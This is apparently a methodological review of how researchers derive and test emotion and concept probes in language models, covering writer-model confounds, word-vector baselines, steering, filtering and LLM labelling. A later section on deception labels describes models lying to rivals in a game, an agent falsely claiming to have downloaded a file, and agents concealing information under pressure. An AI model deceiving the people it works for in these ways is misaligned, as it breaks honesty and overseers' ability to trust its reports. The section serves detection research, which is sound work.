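Reading the stories doesn't settle the matter either. Hollowell checked 300 of them by hand and found that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion and none used the forbidden word. In one reader's judgement, then, the stories do contain the emotion, but it is harder to check what else they contain. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the settings may partly confound their vectors, and that vectors from stories may favour "stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

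Hollowell took 16 vectors for fear, including "afraid", "scared" and "panicked", and found the 20 passages in a large collection of other texts on which each was most active. The 16 lists had 320 places in total but contained only 72 different passages, and Hollowell describes the whole group of vectors as a single detector of racing hearts. One possible reason for the overlap is that distress is common in ordinary text. Another is that the prompt told the writing model to use bodily sensations and not to name fear, which would lead it to mention racing hearts often.

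### Claude's stories in another model

Hollowell studied a different model, the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The original stories were unavailable, so Hollowell had the same writer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 205,200 new stories.

The main comparison is with human ratings of two dimensions that psychologists use to describe emotions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated a person feels). "Serene" and "ecstatic" are both pleasant but differ in arousal. PCA, applied this time to the 171 emotion vectors, finds the direction along which they differ most, then the direction along which they differ second most. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the emotions' positions along the first direction correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and their positions along the second correlated with arousal ratings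 at 0.66. For Gemma, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. The ratings cover only 45 of the emotions, so the 95% interval for Gemma's valence correlation is wide (0.54 to 0.85), and the difference from Claude's may be due to chance.

Hollowell nevertheless considers the valence result replicated but not the arousal result. The arousal correlation appeared only in the later layers, and only with the full list of emotions. Its median was 0.43 on random subsets of 27 emotions. Another group had reported that no single component captured arousal in three other models, and Hollowell attributes the disagreement to that group's shorter list.

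Hollowell's main caveat is that the results describe how Gemma represents emotion as Claude renders it in fiction, and may not hold for emotion in other text. Hollowell deliberately kept Claude as the writer because, if every subject model wrote its own stories, a difference between two models could come from the stories or from how the models represent them. The replication also rules out one kind of circularity, since Claude wrote the stories and a model from another company read them. But it doesn't separate a_e from c_we in the sum a_e + c_we, so two models can agree because both represent envy or because both pick up the same habits in Claude's prose.

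Hollowell's check on other text can't show that the vectors represent emotions outside Claude's stories. Hollowell ran the vectors over 47,274 documents from public collections, took the 723 on which they were most active, and measured which emotions tended to be active on the same tokens. Across all 14,535 pairs of emotions, this tendency had a correlation of 0.91 with the similarity of the vectors. But some of that agreement is automatic, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will give nearly the same readings on any text.

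### Changing the writer

Researchers need more than one writer to separate the two terms. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then read both sets. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

| Subject model | Writer | Valence | Arousal |
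|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence result holds whichever model writes the stories, but the arousal correlation depends much more on the writer than on the subject model. Apertus also gives a higher arousal correlation on Gemma's stories than on its own, so the explanation can't be that each model represents its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of excitement, but they leave testing this to later work.

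These are peak values, which make valence look steadier than it is. On the Apertus stories, Gemma's valence correlation falls to nearly zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovers to only about 0.2 in the last layers. A group that followed the original recipe and looked two-thirds of the way through the model might well have reported that Gemma-4-E4B has no valence direction. The formula that van der Ben and colleagues print also leaves out step 3, but this doesn't change the correlations because standard PCA already subtracts the mean.

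Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, used larger sets of stories and more writers but only six emotions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL-8B each wrote about 1,200 stories per emotion, and vectors were computed in three subject models. Across the subject models, the arousal correlation was 0.51 to 0.58 on Gemini's stories, 0.25 to 0.30 on Qwen3-Max's, and 0.78 to 0.81 on Qwen3-VL's. A correlation over six points is very unstable, so none of these numbers is a good estimate of how well a model represents arousal. But for each writer's stories, the correlation changed very little from one subject model to the next. Qwen3-VL, which was also one of the subjects, had no advantage over the other two on its own stories.

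Xing and colleagues also compared the vectors directly. Within one subject model, vectors for the same emotion from two different writers had an average cosine similarity between 0.60 and 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions are near 0. If each vector is the sum of a part that both writers share and an unrelated part of its own, the cosine is the shared part's fraction of the squared length, so roughly a third of the squared length would be specific to the writer. The two Qwen models followed the same prompt, but their vectors were no closer to each other (0.67 to 0.69) than Qwen3-Max's were to Gemini's (0.70 to 0.71). Using writers from different companies therefore does not always make the vectors differ more.

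Filtering the stories can change the result as much as changing the model that writes them. When Xing and colleagues kept only stories whose emotion Qwen3-VL identified correctly, the average arousal correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.80 for Qwen3-Max's stories and fell from 0.79 to 0.62 for Qwen3-VL's. The filter left only 188 and 82 stories per emotion, respectively, so the smaller samples may account for part of the change. Still, a group that tried several writers and filters and reported only the best result could make the arousal correlation look much stronger than most of those choices would show.

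The evidence is mixed. Hollowell cites earlier work in which emotion vectors from different datasets were interchangeable with little loss, and leaves open whether the geometry in Gemma 2 would hold with a different writer. The crossed experiments suggest that it would for valence, at least at the best layer, but that results for arousal depend on the writer.

### How much the words give away

A story written under a ban on the word "desperate" can still contain words associated with desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues give an example story about a man who has lost his job, whose wife has left him and who faces arrest. The story never describes him as desperate, but many of its words often appear near that word in other texts.

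Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much can be recovered from such vocabulary without a language model reading the story. The method uses static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. "Sharp" therefore has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged the vectors of each story's words, which discards their order, and then followed the same steps as before by averaging the stories for each emotion, subtracting the mean of the other emotions, and projecting out the neutral directions.

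Barenholtz did not have access to the original stories either, so the test used a public set that Qwen2.5-7B had written from the same prompt, with one story for each combination of 12 emotions and 100 topics. Of the 1,300 generated texts, which included neutral dialogues, 493 were discarded, almost all because they named an emotion. This left 709 stories, not counting the dialogues. The directions came from three quarters of the topics, and the test stories came from the rest.

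The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a random story about an emotion scores higher on that emotion's direction than a random story about a different emotion. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Direction | AUC | Correct choice among 12 emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the words in the training stories | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
| Vector of the emotion's name, no stories | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
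| Chance | 0.50 | 8% |

The ranges cover three sets of word vectors. In the second row, a direction built only from the word "desperate" and the other eleven names has an AUC about three quarters of the way from chance to that of the story directions, on stories that never use those names. The results also carry over to human writing. On Reddit comments labeled for 27 emotions, the AUC was 0.79 to 0.82, and it fell by only about a point when Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

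A linear direction in averaged word vectors can separate the emotions, even on new topics and in stories that never name the emotion. A language model learns the same associations between words, so its activations could separate the stories for the same reason. All three results are therefore much weaker evidence for an emotion concept than is commonly argued.

This doesn't show that Claude's emotion vectors contain nothing else. Barenholtz did not run a language model on the twelve-emotion stories, so there is no direct comparison. Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote those stories, often named the emotion against instructions, so it may have used obvious vocabulary in the others too. Claude's stories could be harder for word vectors, and Hollowell found no forbidden words in the 300 he checked. On sentences about pain, where Barenholtz could use the original texts, word vectors reached an AUC of 0.85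 to 0.88 against matched controls, and 25 language models reached 0.91 to 1.00.

Discarding stories also leaves the emotions with different mixes of topics, since between 41 and 91 of the 100 stories per emotion were kept. Step 3 removes the topics only if every emotion has the same ones. If the remaining stories about desperation are mostly about losing a home, that topic becomes part of the direction for desperation.

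Before its first layer, Gemma turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, much like a static word vector. Hollowell applied the recipe to these numbers, using stories that Claude wrote, and compared the resulting vectors with those from layer 31. The valence correlation was 0.48 before the first layer and 0.72 at layer 31, while the arousal correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67. The cosine similarity between "afraid" and "scared" rose from 0.96 to 0.99. This suggests that the words alone account for much of the valence structure, while the network has to compute arousal from context. But the choice of writer also matters most for arousal, which makes it harder to use arousal as evidence of what the subject model adds.

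### What steering adds

Static word vectors can't provide evidence about steering, because there is no running model to steer. Barenholtz therefore excludes steering from the argument, and also excludes tests in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector, Claude's preferences shifted, so something in that vector affected what the model did. A lexical explanation of the decoding results doesn't account for that effect.

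But adding the vector adds both a_e and c_we, so a change in behaviour doesn't show which of them caused it. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the cause may be the situation rather than the emotion or the writer's habits. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction for "running out of options" would look much like a direction for desperation. Peiris cites two results from the original study. Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more on tasks, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector also made it cheat more, this time with outbursts in capital letters. Peiris thinks a situation explains this better than an emotion does. That is possible, but people can be desperate and still composed, and the results don't rule out either explanation.

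Adding more writers wouldn't resolve this dispute, because both people and models put desperate characters in desperate situations. Using the same topics for every emotion, such as the one about the two friends and the job, helps a little. But each topic is only one sentence, and the writer makes up the rest of the situation to suit the emotion.

Xing and colleagues come closest to testing which part of a vector produces the steering effect. They combined vectors from three subject models and seven sources (the three sets of stories and four sets of images) to find the directions that the sources share, and split each of Qwen3-VL's emotion vectors into a part within those directions and a remainder. They showed the model photographs of faces, added one part or the other to its activations, and measured how likely it was to name the emotion. The shared part worked slightly better than the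 whole vector, and the remainder did almost nothing. This suggests that the peculiarities of a source contribute little to the effect. But the experiment measured only a single emotion word, so it is unknown whether the same holds for a behaviour such as cheating. Longer outputs also require a judge, which has its own associations.

The same study also shows that steering is a weak test of what a vector represents, because quite different vectors can pass it. Within a model, vectors from stories and vectors from images had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, yet both kinds changed the model's interpretation of faces by similar amounts.

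A decoding score also cannot replace a steering test. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment, and found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for steering towards it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions close to the plain difference of means, which the emotion recipe uses.

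Researchers can also intervene with vectors computed from human writing. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed directions for eight emotions from 7,417 Reddit comments in two small Qwen models. They removed these directions from the activations while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. As a control, they removed random directions, changing the activations by the same amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than the control in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews the extra loss was about 0.6 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models seem to make slight use of something in these directions, but Khan and colleagues don't claim that it is specifically emotional.

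People are grateful for different things from those that disgust them, so topics don't cancel out in human comments the way they do in the stories. A vector made from Reddit comments reflects Reddit's habits instead of Claude's.

### Choices for the envy study

The group in the invented envy study can keep its matched pairs, which serve the same purpose for two conditions as the shared topics do for 171. It should have at least two and preferably three models write the pairs from the same prompt and topics. Averaging the resulting vectors reduces the part specific to each writer. If two writers' vectors have a cosine of 0.65, and the parts they don't share are unrelated, each vector has a cosine of 0.81 with the shared direction, and the average of three such vectors has a cosine of 0.92 with it. Averaging won't remove habits that all three writers share. The group should also report the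 results for each writer separately, and test one writer's vector on another's stories.

The subject model should read these texts rather than write them. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used third-person passages to compare models, because role-play and first-person generation can shift the resulting direction.

The group should keep some topics out of the training data, the same ones for envious and other passages. A random split isn't enough, because passages on the same topic share characters and props. New topics from the same writer are still an easy test, as the word vectors showed. When a passage fails the filter, the group should replace it or drop its twin as well, and publish how many passages it discarded for each writer and condition. Relabelling the remaining passages is a separate step.

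The word-vector baseline takes little effort, and Barenholtz has published a script that runs it on any labelled set of texts. If averaged word vectors separate the envious passages with an AUC of 0.87 and the subject model's activations do so with 0.90, the group has learned mostly about vocabulary. It can also include pairs on which the baseline has to fail:

- Her desk partner got the solo that she wanted.
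- She got the solo that her desk partner wanted.

Both sentences contain exactly the same words, so their averages are identical, but only the first gives the violinist a reason for envy. A probe for her envy that distinguishes them must use more than the unordered words.

For the final test, the group needs passages written by people, labeled by human readers, and free of "envy", "jealous" and related words. Such passages are scarce, but testing requires far fewer of them than training. They also suit testing better, because differences in topic matter less when the vector already comes from balanced stories. If the vector works on stories from three models but fails on novels, it has probably captured how models portray envy.

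Finally, the group should publish the passages themselves, not just the prompt, because each run of the prompt produces different stories. Barenholtz had to test the claims about Claude on stories by a much weaker model, and Hollowell cannot say how much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.72 comes from the subject model and how much from the new stories. Hollowell released the vectors, the scripts and the 300 stories from the hand check, but only instructions for generating the other 204,900. Van der Ben and colleagues released their dataset, so anyone investigating why Gemma's stories bring out arousal can read them.

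## Filtering and labelling examples for a probe

The invented study is based on work on envy by Abdelwahab and colleagues. They describe how they filtered and labelled generated texts in enough detail for a reader to follow the process from the raw sentences to the finished probe.

### From old books to labelled pairs

They built their examples from books on Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library. They split the books into sentences and took one to three consecutive sentences as a template. They then used GPT-4o to keep only templates that had complete, coherent sentences, contained no stray words or chapter numbers, and were mainly about people. This left 30,000 templates, which can be used for every concept because they aren't tied to any particular one.

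GPT-4o then wrote two new texts for each template, keeping the sentence structure but changing the meaning. One prompt gave the concept's definition and asked for a text in which the concept is obvious. The other asked for a text unrelated to the concept or its opposite. The setting changed every five examples, such as from the workplace to sports to social media. In one template, a narrator kisses a woman's hand in tears. In the envious version, the narrator scrolls through someone's flawless selfies and closes the laptop with a suppressed sigh. In the unrelated version, the narrator admires a profile picture, leaves a heartfelt comment and waits for a reply.

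A word search removed every pair in which either text named the concept. For envy, it used the stems "jealous" and "env". If the search matched plain strings, it also removed pairs that mention an envelope or the environment. This is harmless, but it shows how easily a filter can remove more than intended.

Finally, GPT-4o relabelled every text. The prompt, only a few lines long, gives the definition and asks for a 1 if the text implies the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. As Abdelwahab and colleagues describe the rule, a pair was kept whenever its two texts received different labels. A pair whose labels were reversed would therefore stay, with the supposedly neutral text as the positive example.

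| Concept | Texts in the dataset | Texts labelled by hand | Texts used to score GPT-4o | GPT-4o matches people | Probe matches GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 397 | 360 | 98% | 91% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 500 | 471 | 93% | 95% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 500 | 500 | 92% | 90% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 600 | 600 | 92% | 96% |

The last column is for layer 15 of Llama-3-8B.

### How good the labels are

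The group revised the labelling prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 texts. Using the same texts to revise and score a prompt inflates the score. The effect is probably small here because all four concepts use the same short prompt with only the definition changed.

The treatment of unclear texts matters more. GPT-4o's scores for ambition and envy counted only texts whose majority label would stay the same if the annotators who had marked them borderline switched their labels. This removed 37 ambition texts and 29 envy texts. Over all 500 envy texts, GPT-4o's accuracy would be 88% if it got every removed text wrong and 93% if it got every one right. What counts as right for these 29 is debatable, but GPT-4o had to label such texts in the full dataset too. If they are as common there as in the sample, the envy dataset contains nearly 900 of them,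 each labelled as a definite 0 or 1.

Four people labelled the texts for ambition, and they agreed with one another as closely as the four who labelled the texts for envy. The texts for investigation had only one labeller, as did those for democracy. For these two concepts, the 92% is therefore agreement with a single person, and it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed.

### What the probe's accuracy measures

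The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the texts, used 10% for validation and tested it on the remaining 20%, all with GPT-4o's labels. For envy, the probe matches GPT-4o's labels more often (95%) than those labels match people's (93%). This can happen when a probe learns the model's labelling tendencies along with the concept.

If both figures held for the same texts, the probe would agree with people on between 88% and 98% of them. Agreement would be 98% if the probe corrected a mistake every time it disagreed with GPT-4o, 88% if it added a new one every time, and about 89% if its disagreements were unrelated to GPT-4o's mistakes. Only human labels on the test texts could narrow the range.

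Abdelwahab and colleagues ran several controls, but most of them test whether the probe learns the concept by itself instead of finding it in the activations, which is a separate question from whether the labels are correct. When they randomised the training labels or the input tokens, accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50% in every layer of every model. A probe trained on random labels will score about 50% on a balanced test set whatever the real labels stand for, so the result would be the same if "envious" in this dataset really meant "unhappy".

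They also compressed the activations so that the probe had fewer weights to learn. For envy at layer 15, accuracy was 74% with 20 weights, 87% with 80 and 95% with all 4,096. A probe with 80 weights has little capacity to compute a concept itself, so its accuracy is decent evidence that the activations already separate the two sets of texts, though it doesn't show what separates them.

The average of the fixed token vectors before the first layer was enough to match 87% of the labels for ambition, so vocabulary alone can reproduce most of these labels, as in Barenholtz's test.

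Abdelwahab and colleagues respond with a test on longer texts. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences in which the concept appears only in the two sentences that connect the paragraphs. The output of a probe that reads the latest token rises above 0.5 in those sentences and drops again afterwards. The output of a probe that reads the average over the whole story so far does not, and they conclude that the subject model represents more than a bag of words. But averaging over hundreds of words dilutes almost any signal, so a fairer comparison would be a probe that reads the average over the current sentence alone. Its output might well rise and fall in the same places. The prompt also asked GPT-4o to make the concept obvious in the connecting sentences, and the researchers used GPT-4o's own labels to decide which stories to keep.

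The examples in the paper's appendix suggest that a probe could also rely on unhappiness. In four of the five envy pairs, the envious character is visibly unhappy, and nobody in the five twins is, so a detector of bad moods would do well on such pairs. Two of the five envious texts also contain "discontent", a word from the definition in the prompt. A search for "envy" and "jealous" doesn't catch it. The five printed pairs aren't a random sample, so these patterns may not hold for the whole dataset, but counting how often the definition's words occur in the envious texts and in their twins takes only minutes.

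### How a filter selects

Suppose a writer model produces 2,000 passages that really do express envy. Half are stereotypical, about a neighbour's new car or a rival's promotion. The other half are less typical, such as one in which a surgeon praises a colleague's technique and then quietly stops referring patients to her. A labelling model accepts 95% of the stereotypical passages and 75% of the others. This leaves 950 stereotypical passages and 750 others, so the stereotypical share rises from 50% to 56%.

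The general rule is that a filter multiplies the odds of a stereotypical passage by the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

new odds = old odds × (0.95 / 0.75) = 1 × 1.27

A single filter with these rates does little harm, but a study usually has several, such as a coherence check, a second labelling model and a confidence threshold. If three filters each have this ratio, the odds rise to 2.03 and the stereotypical share to 67%. Running one model three times with the same prompt would not have this effect, because the first pass would already have removed nearly everything the model would reject.

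When the surgeon's passage fails, keeping only complete pairs removes its twin too, so surgeons don't become a sign that envy is absent. Instead, they disappear from the whole dataset, including the test set, where they would have been most useful. Suppose a probe recognises envy in 95% of the accepted stereotypical passages, 90% of the accepted atypical ones and half of the 300 that the labelling model rejected. It finds 93% of the envy in the filtered test set but 86% across all 2,000 passages.

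Filtering is still reasonable, because writer models do miss the target, and without a filter their failures would enter the training data as positive examples. But the rejected passages can be failures, unusual examples of envy, or a mix of the two. The acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to read a sample of the rejected passages. Abdelwahab and colleagues report the final size of each dataset but not how many pairs each step removed, so readers can't judge how heavily GPT-4o filtered the data.

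### Labelling without sight of the intended answer

A labelling model that is shown the writer's intended label may just repeat it. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used labelling both with and without the intended label shown. Its probes predict whether a request to an AI agent will need outside information, whether it will need any processing, such as a calculation, and whether it will change something in the world. These three yes-or-no labels make eight classes.

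GPT-5-mini wrote 1,680 requests, a large part of the data, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed them with the intended labels in its prompt. Gemini accepted 97.3% at the first attempt. This high rate may reflect excellent requests, or the labels in the prompt may have biased Gemini's review.

The second set consists of 220 requests with misleading wording. One gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the question. GPT-5 wrote the requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the proposed labels. A match with the proposed labels is stronger evidence here, because a model that guessed would get all three right only one time in eight. The researchers froze the set before evaluating any probe on it, so nobody could drop the items on which the probes did badly. They never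 used it for training or for choosing a layer.

The probes did much worse on the misleading requests. Across four subject models, they got all three labels right on 58% to 62% of these requests, compared with 92.5% to 94.8% of the main test requests. Classifiers that used only the text, without a subject model's activations, fell from 83–86% to 36–39%. A good part of the main result therefore depends on surface wording, though the probes still scored about 20 points higher than the text classifiers on the misleading requests. The two sets differ in difficulty as well as in how the models labelled them, so the drop does not measure the effect of blind labelling.

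Blind labelling still filters the data, because a request was kept only if Claude gave it the intended labels, so requests that misled Claude were removed. When a candidate failed, GPT-5 received a list of its defects and an instruction not to weaken the requirements to get approval, then tried again. Such a loop tends to move the texts towards what the reviewing model recognises. Because all the checks were automatic, a request stays in the set if GPT-5 and Claude misread it in the same way.

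The labelling rules can also account for part of a result. Choo and colleagues decide whether a request changes the world by its literal verb, so "find a hotel" doesn't, even if the user obviously means to book one. Such rules make labels repeatable but also make them depend partly on the choice of verb. The probes learned these conventions from 1,600 labelled examples. When the researchers asked the same subject models to classify the requests in words, with the definitions and four examples, accuracy was only 54% to 69%. They describe the capability information as "structured but silent", meaning that it is present in the activations but not reliably expressed. That may be true, but one would also expect this result if 1,600 examples teach a convention better than four. Choo and colleagues concede that the two methods have different kinds of access to the model. A probe trained on a handful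 of examples would be a closer match for the prompt.

### When correctness is the label

Uncertainty probes predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct, so researchers need examples labelled for correctness. These labels depend on facts outside the answer, whereas a reader can usually tell from a passage whether its narrator is envious.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on seven sets of questions. For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, a program compared the answer with the key, so no labelling model was needed. Labelling a free-text answer requires deciding whether it means the same as the key, even if the wording differs. The researchers tried three ways of labelling Qwen-3-8B's answers: Rouge, which counts overlapping words; AlignScore, a smaller model that scores factual consistency; and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite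 as a judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUC, which is partly why the researchers recommend judge labels.

The AUC alone doesn't support this recommendation. The researchers varied the training labels but kept the same test labels, which appear to be the judge's own, since the paper treats these as ground truth. If so, a probe scores higher when it reproduces the judge's mistakes, and a labelling method that made as many mistakes, but on different answers, would have scored lower than the judge.

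A smaller check in the appendix gives better evidence. A person labelled 100 answers from each set of free-text questions, and the table shows how often each method agreed with that person, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Labelling method | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L | 85% (0.68) | 55% (0.23) | 95% (0.76) |
| AlignScore | 87% (0.73) | 60% (0.22) | 95% (0.76) |
| Gemini judge | 98% (0.96) | 94% (0.82) | 97% (0.88) |

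The judge's labels are far better on the science questions of SciQ and better by two answers in a hundred on PopQA. Testing all the probes on human labels would show whether the judge's labels also produce better probes. If they do, and label quality is the cause, the probes' advantage should be large on SciQ and nearly vanish on PopQA.

Gemini's labels had a kappa of 0.96 on quiz answers, but it failed as a judge of claims about books. Srey and colleagues also had models write freely about people, books, films and other subjects, then split the text into single claims and labelled each one. In a check on 104 claims about books, Gemini labelled every claim true. Its kappa was 0, because a label that never varies carries no information. Raw agreement can still be high when most claims are true, and GPT-5.4-mini, which replaced Gemini for this part of the study, judged 87% to 95% of the claims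 about books correct, depending on the subject model.

The standard for correctness also depended on whether the judge had a reference text. For one set of biographies, it had one and had to reject any claim the text didn't fully support. For a second set, about other people, it had no reference. The judge marked 33% of Qwen's claims correct under the first standard and 67% under the second; for Gemma, the figures were 40% and 78%. The different people may explain some of this, but the first standard also counts a true claim as wrong if the reference omits it. The second standard can count a false claim as correct, because a judge without a reference relies on what it learned in training. If it learned the same popular falsehood as the subject model, the falsehood enters the dataset labelled as a correct, confident answer.

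### When deception is the label

Deception requires even more context to label. In one scenario from DeceptionBench, a benchmark for deceptive behaviour, a model plays a celebrity's publicist and has to invent a health problem to excuse missed appearances. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a gracious tweet about exhaustion and doctor's orders. A reader who doesn't know that the celebrity is well can't tell from the tweet alone that it is deceptive.

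Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, wanted to test an automatic deception detector on a benchmark that a model had originally labelled, with one label per scenario. They therefore had two experts label 600 of DeepSeek-R1's outputs by hand, giving separate labels to each response and the reasoning written before it. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.84 for responses and 0.87 for reasoning. These figures measure only how well the experts agreed with each other, not how accurate the benchmark's original labels were.

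Agreement varied widely by subject, with a kappa of 0.91 for responses about health and 0.55 for those about education. Cai and colleagues explain that in education the experts had trouble distinguishing strategic vagueness from the simplification that teaching requires. The experts settled all 86 disagreements by discussion, so every output has a label. But a probe trained on the education scenarios would still be learning a distinction that two specialists did not make consistently when working independently.

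The experts labelled responses and reasoning separately, and found 284 deceptive responses but only 237 cases of deceptive reasoning. So in at least 47 of the 600 outputs, the response was deceptive but the reasoning wasn't. If each scenario had only one label, a probe trained on activations from the reasoning would learn from the wrong label in those cases.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made labelling easier by putting the relevant facts into the task. For example, a tool's output shows an agent that a file doesn't exist, and the agent either reports this or claims to have downloaded the file. Claude Fable 5 labelled the agents' behaviour. On a sample of 100 cases, each judged by five volunteers, it agreed with the volunteers' combined verdict 97% of the time. Given the sample size, the true rate could be from about 91% to 99%.

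The disagreements came mainly from implicit concealment, where an agent leaves something out without stating a falsehood. The judge was more sensitive to it than the volunteers were, and may have been right, since people easily miss an omission in a long record. Xu and colleagues measure how much more often agents deceive when they are under pressure or have an incentive. If these conditions also lead to more omissions, part of the measured increase could be differential error. The increases range from 8 to 97 percentage points across nine models and three kinds of task, and most are large enough that only those at the bottom of the range are in doubt. For a probe meant to detect concealment, the overall 97% agreement is nearly useless, because the relevant figure is the agreement on cases of concealment, which must be lower.

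Researchers can label outputs by the instruction instead of judging them, so that whatever a model writes after being told to lie counts as deceptive. This takes little effort, but the label then describes the prompt rather than the output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model sees a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Gemma-2-9B, when instructed to play this way, lied to rivals in 80% of the trials, and instruction labels would count the other 20% as lies too. Checking the answers against the facts can also mislabel examples. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the game with rewards gave rivals a false answer 47% of the time, but only because it gave them the same answer whatever the bit was.

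Jayabahu's main point concerns what happens when two possible labels coincide. With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could therefore have learned either, and nothing in its training data can settle which. With a rival the two are opposites, so for any such probe

AUC for the true bit = 1 − AUC for the prescribed answer

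Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the probe's AUC for the true bit was 0.006, meaning it ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on allies and rivals together recovered the bit from the same activations with an AUC of 1.000, so the activations still contained the truth, and the first probe's failure didn't show that the model had hidden or lost it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, though, and it may only be reading a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it outright.

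Testing on held-out examples of the same kind doesn't reveal the ambiguity. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes that both scored 100% on held-out conversations with allies. On the same rival trials, one had an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. Jayabahu also cites widely varying published results for truth and deception probes. Some probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions detected strategic deception with an AUC of 0.96 or more, while others scored below chance on deceptive models. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains these failures.

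The envy pairs may have the same problem in a milder form. If every envious character is unhappy and every other character is content, the labels "envious" and "unhappy" apply to exactly the same examples. Adding more pairs of the same kind won't separate them. The dataset also needs characters who are unhappy for another reason, such as a violinist grieving for her father, and envious characters who seem cheerful, such as a violinist who toasts the soloist and leaves before the concert.

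### Unclear passages, test labels and discards

The group in the invented envy study can leave unclear passages out of the training set, where losing a few hundred examples makes little difference. It should keep them in the test set with a separate label. It can then report accuracy with and without them in two lines of a table, and show readers how the probe handles passages that people disagree about. Outputs near 0.5 would be reassuring. If the probe is as confident on these passages as on the rest, it has probably learned how the labelling model decides unclear cases.

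Some unclear cases, such as the jealous husbands, are common enough that the definition needs a rule for them, and the group has to word its conclusion to match that rule. If the unclear passages are concentrated in one setting, as they were for education, it is better to report that setting separately or make no claim about it.

People should label the test set, or at least a random part of it, without seeing the labelling model's labels. The model can label the training set, where its mistakes do less damage and there are too many passages for people to label. Researchers can then compare the probe, the people and the labelling model on the same passages and report how often each pair agrees. If the probe agrees with the labelling model on 95% of passages and with people on 88%, much of what it learned is how the labelling model interprets envy. A few hundred passages are enough to detect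 a gap of that size.

It is best to draw this sample before the labelling model filters anything, because human readers would otherwise never see the passages it wrongly rejects, such as the one about the surgeon who stops referring patients. The group will also have to write some test passages, like the one about the two violinists, because a random sample from the writer model may contain none of that kind.

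The group should save each rejected passage with the step that removed it, the intended label, the writer model and the topic. They can then calculate acceptance rates for each writer and topic. A large difference between two topics suggests that the filter is changing the mix. Two people can read 100 randomly chosen discards in an afternoon. If most of them are envious after all, the labelling prompt is too narrow, and the group should revise it before training the probe. Once the probe is trained, the group can run it on the discards in a few minutes to measure its accuracy on the passages that the labelling model was least likely to accept. The group should also include the rejected passages in the published dataset, so that another group can label them with a different model.

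## Naming a feature and scoring the name

SAE features come without names, so the group in the invented envy study must describe what each of the 50 features it picked responds to.

Bills and colleagues introduced the usual method for neurons, and Paulo and colleagues adapted it to SAE features. The scorer's predictions are checked against the subject model's real activations, so a high score is better evidence for a name than a second model's approval of the wording. How much better depends on which texts the scorer sees and what counts as a correct prediction.

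### From activations to a phrase

1. Collect texts. The group runs the subject model and the SAE over a large collection of ordinary text and saves the passages in which the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, which was too few for some features. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features were active 200 times or fewer, and 15% were never active.

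2. Describe the pattern. The explainer receives some of these passages with the activations. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list with one token per line, each followed by its activation, as the research group EleutherAI describes. Paulo and colleagues instead showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 whole passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each passage. In the envy study, one passage might be "Her brother bought the house she wanted", with an activation of 7 on "house", 5 on "wanted" and 0 elsewhere. After reading 40 of these, the explainer writes "resentment of a rival's success".

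3. Predict. The scorer receives this phrase and new passages without their activations. It predicts where the feature is active.

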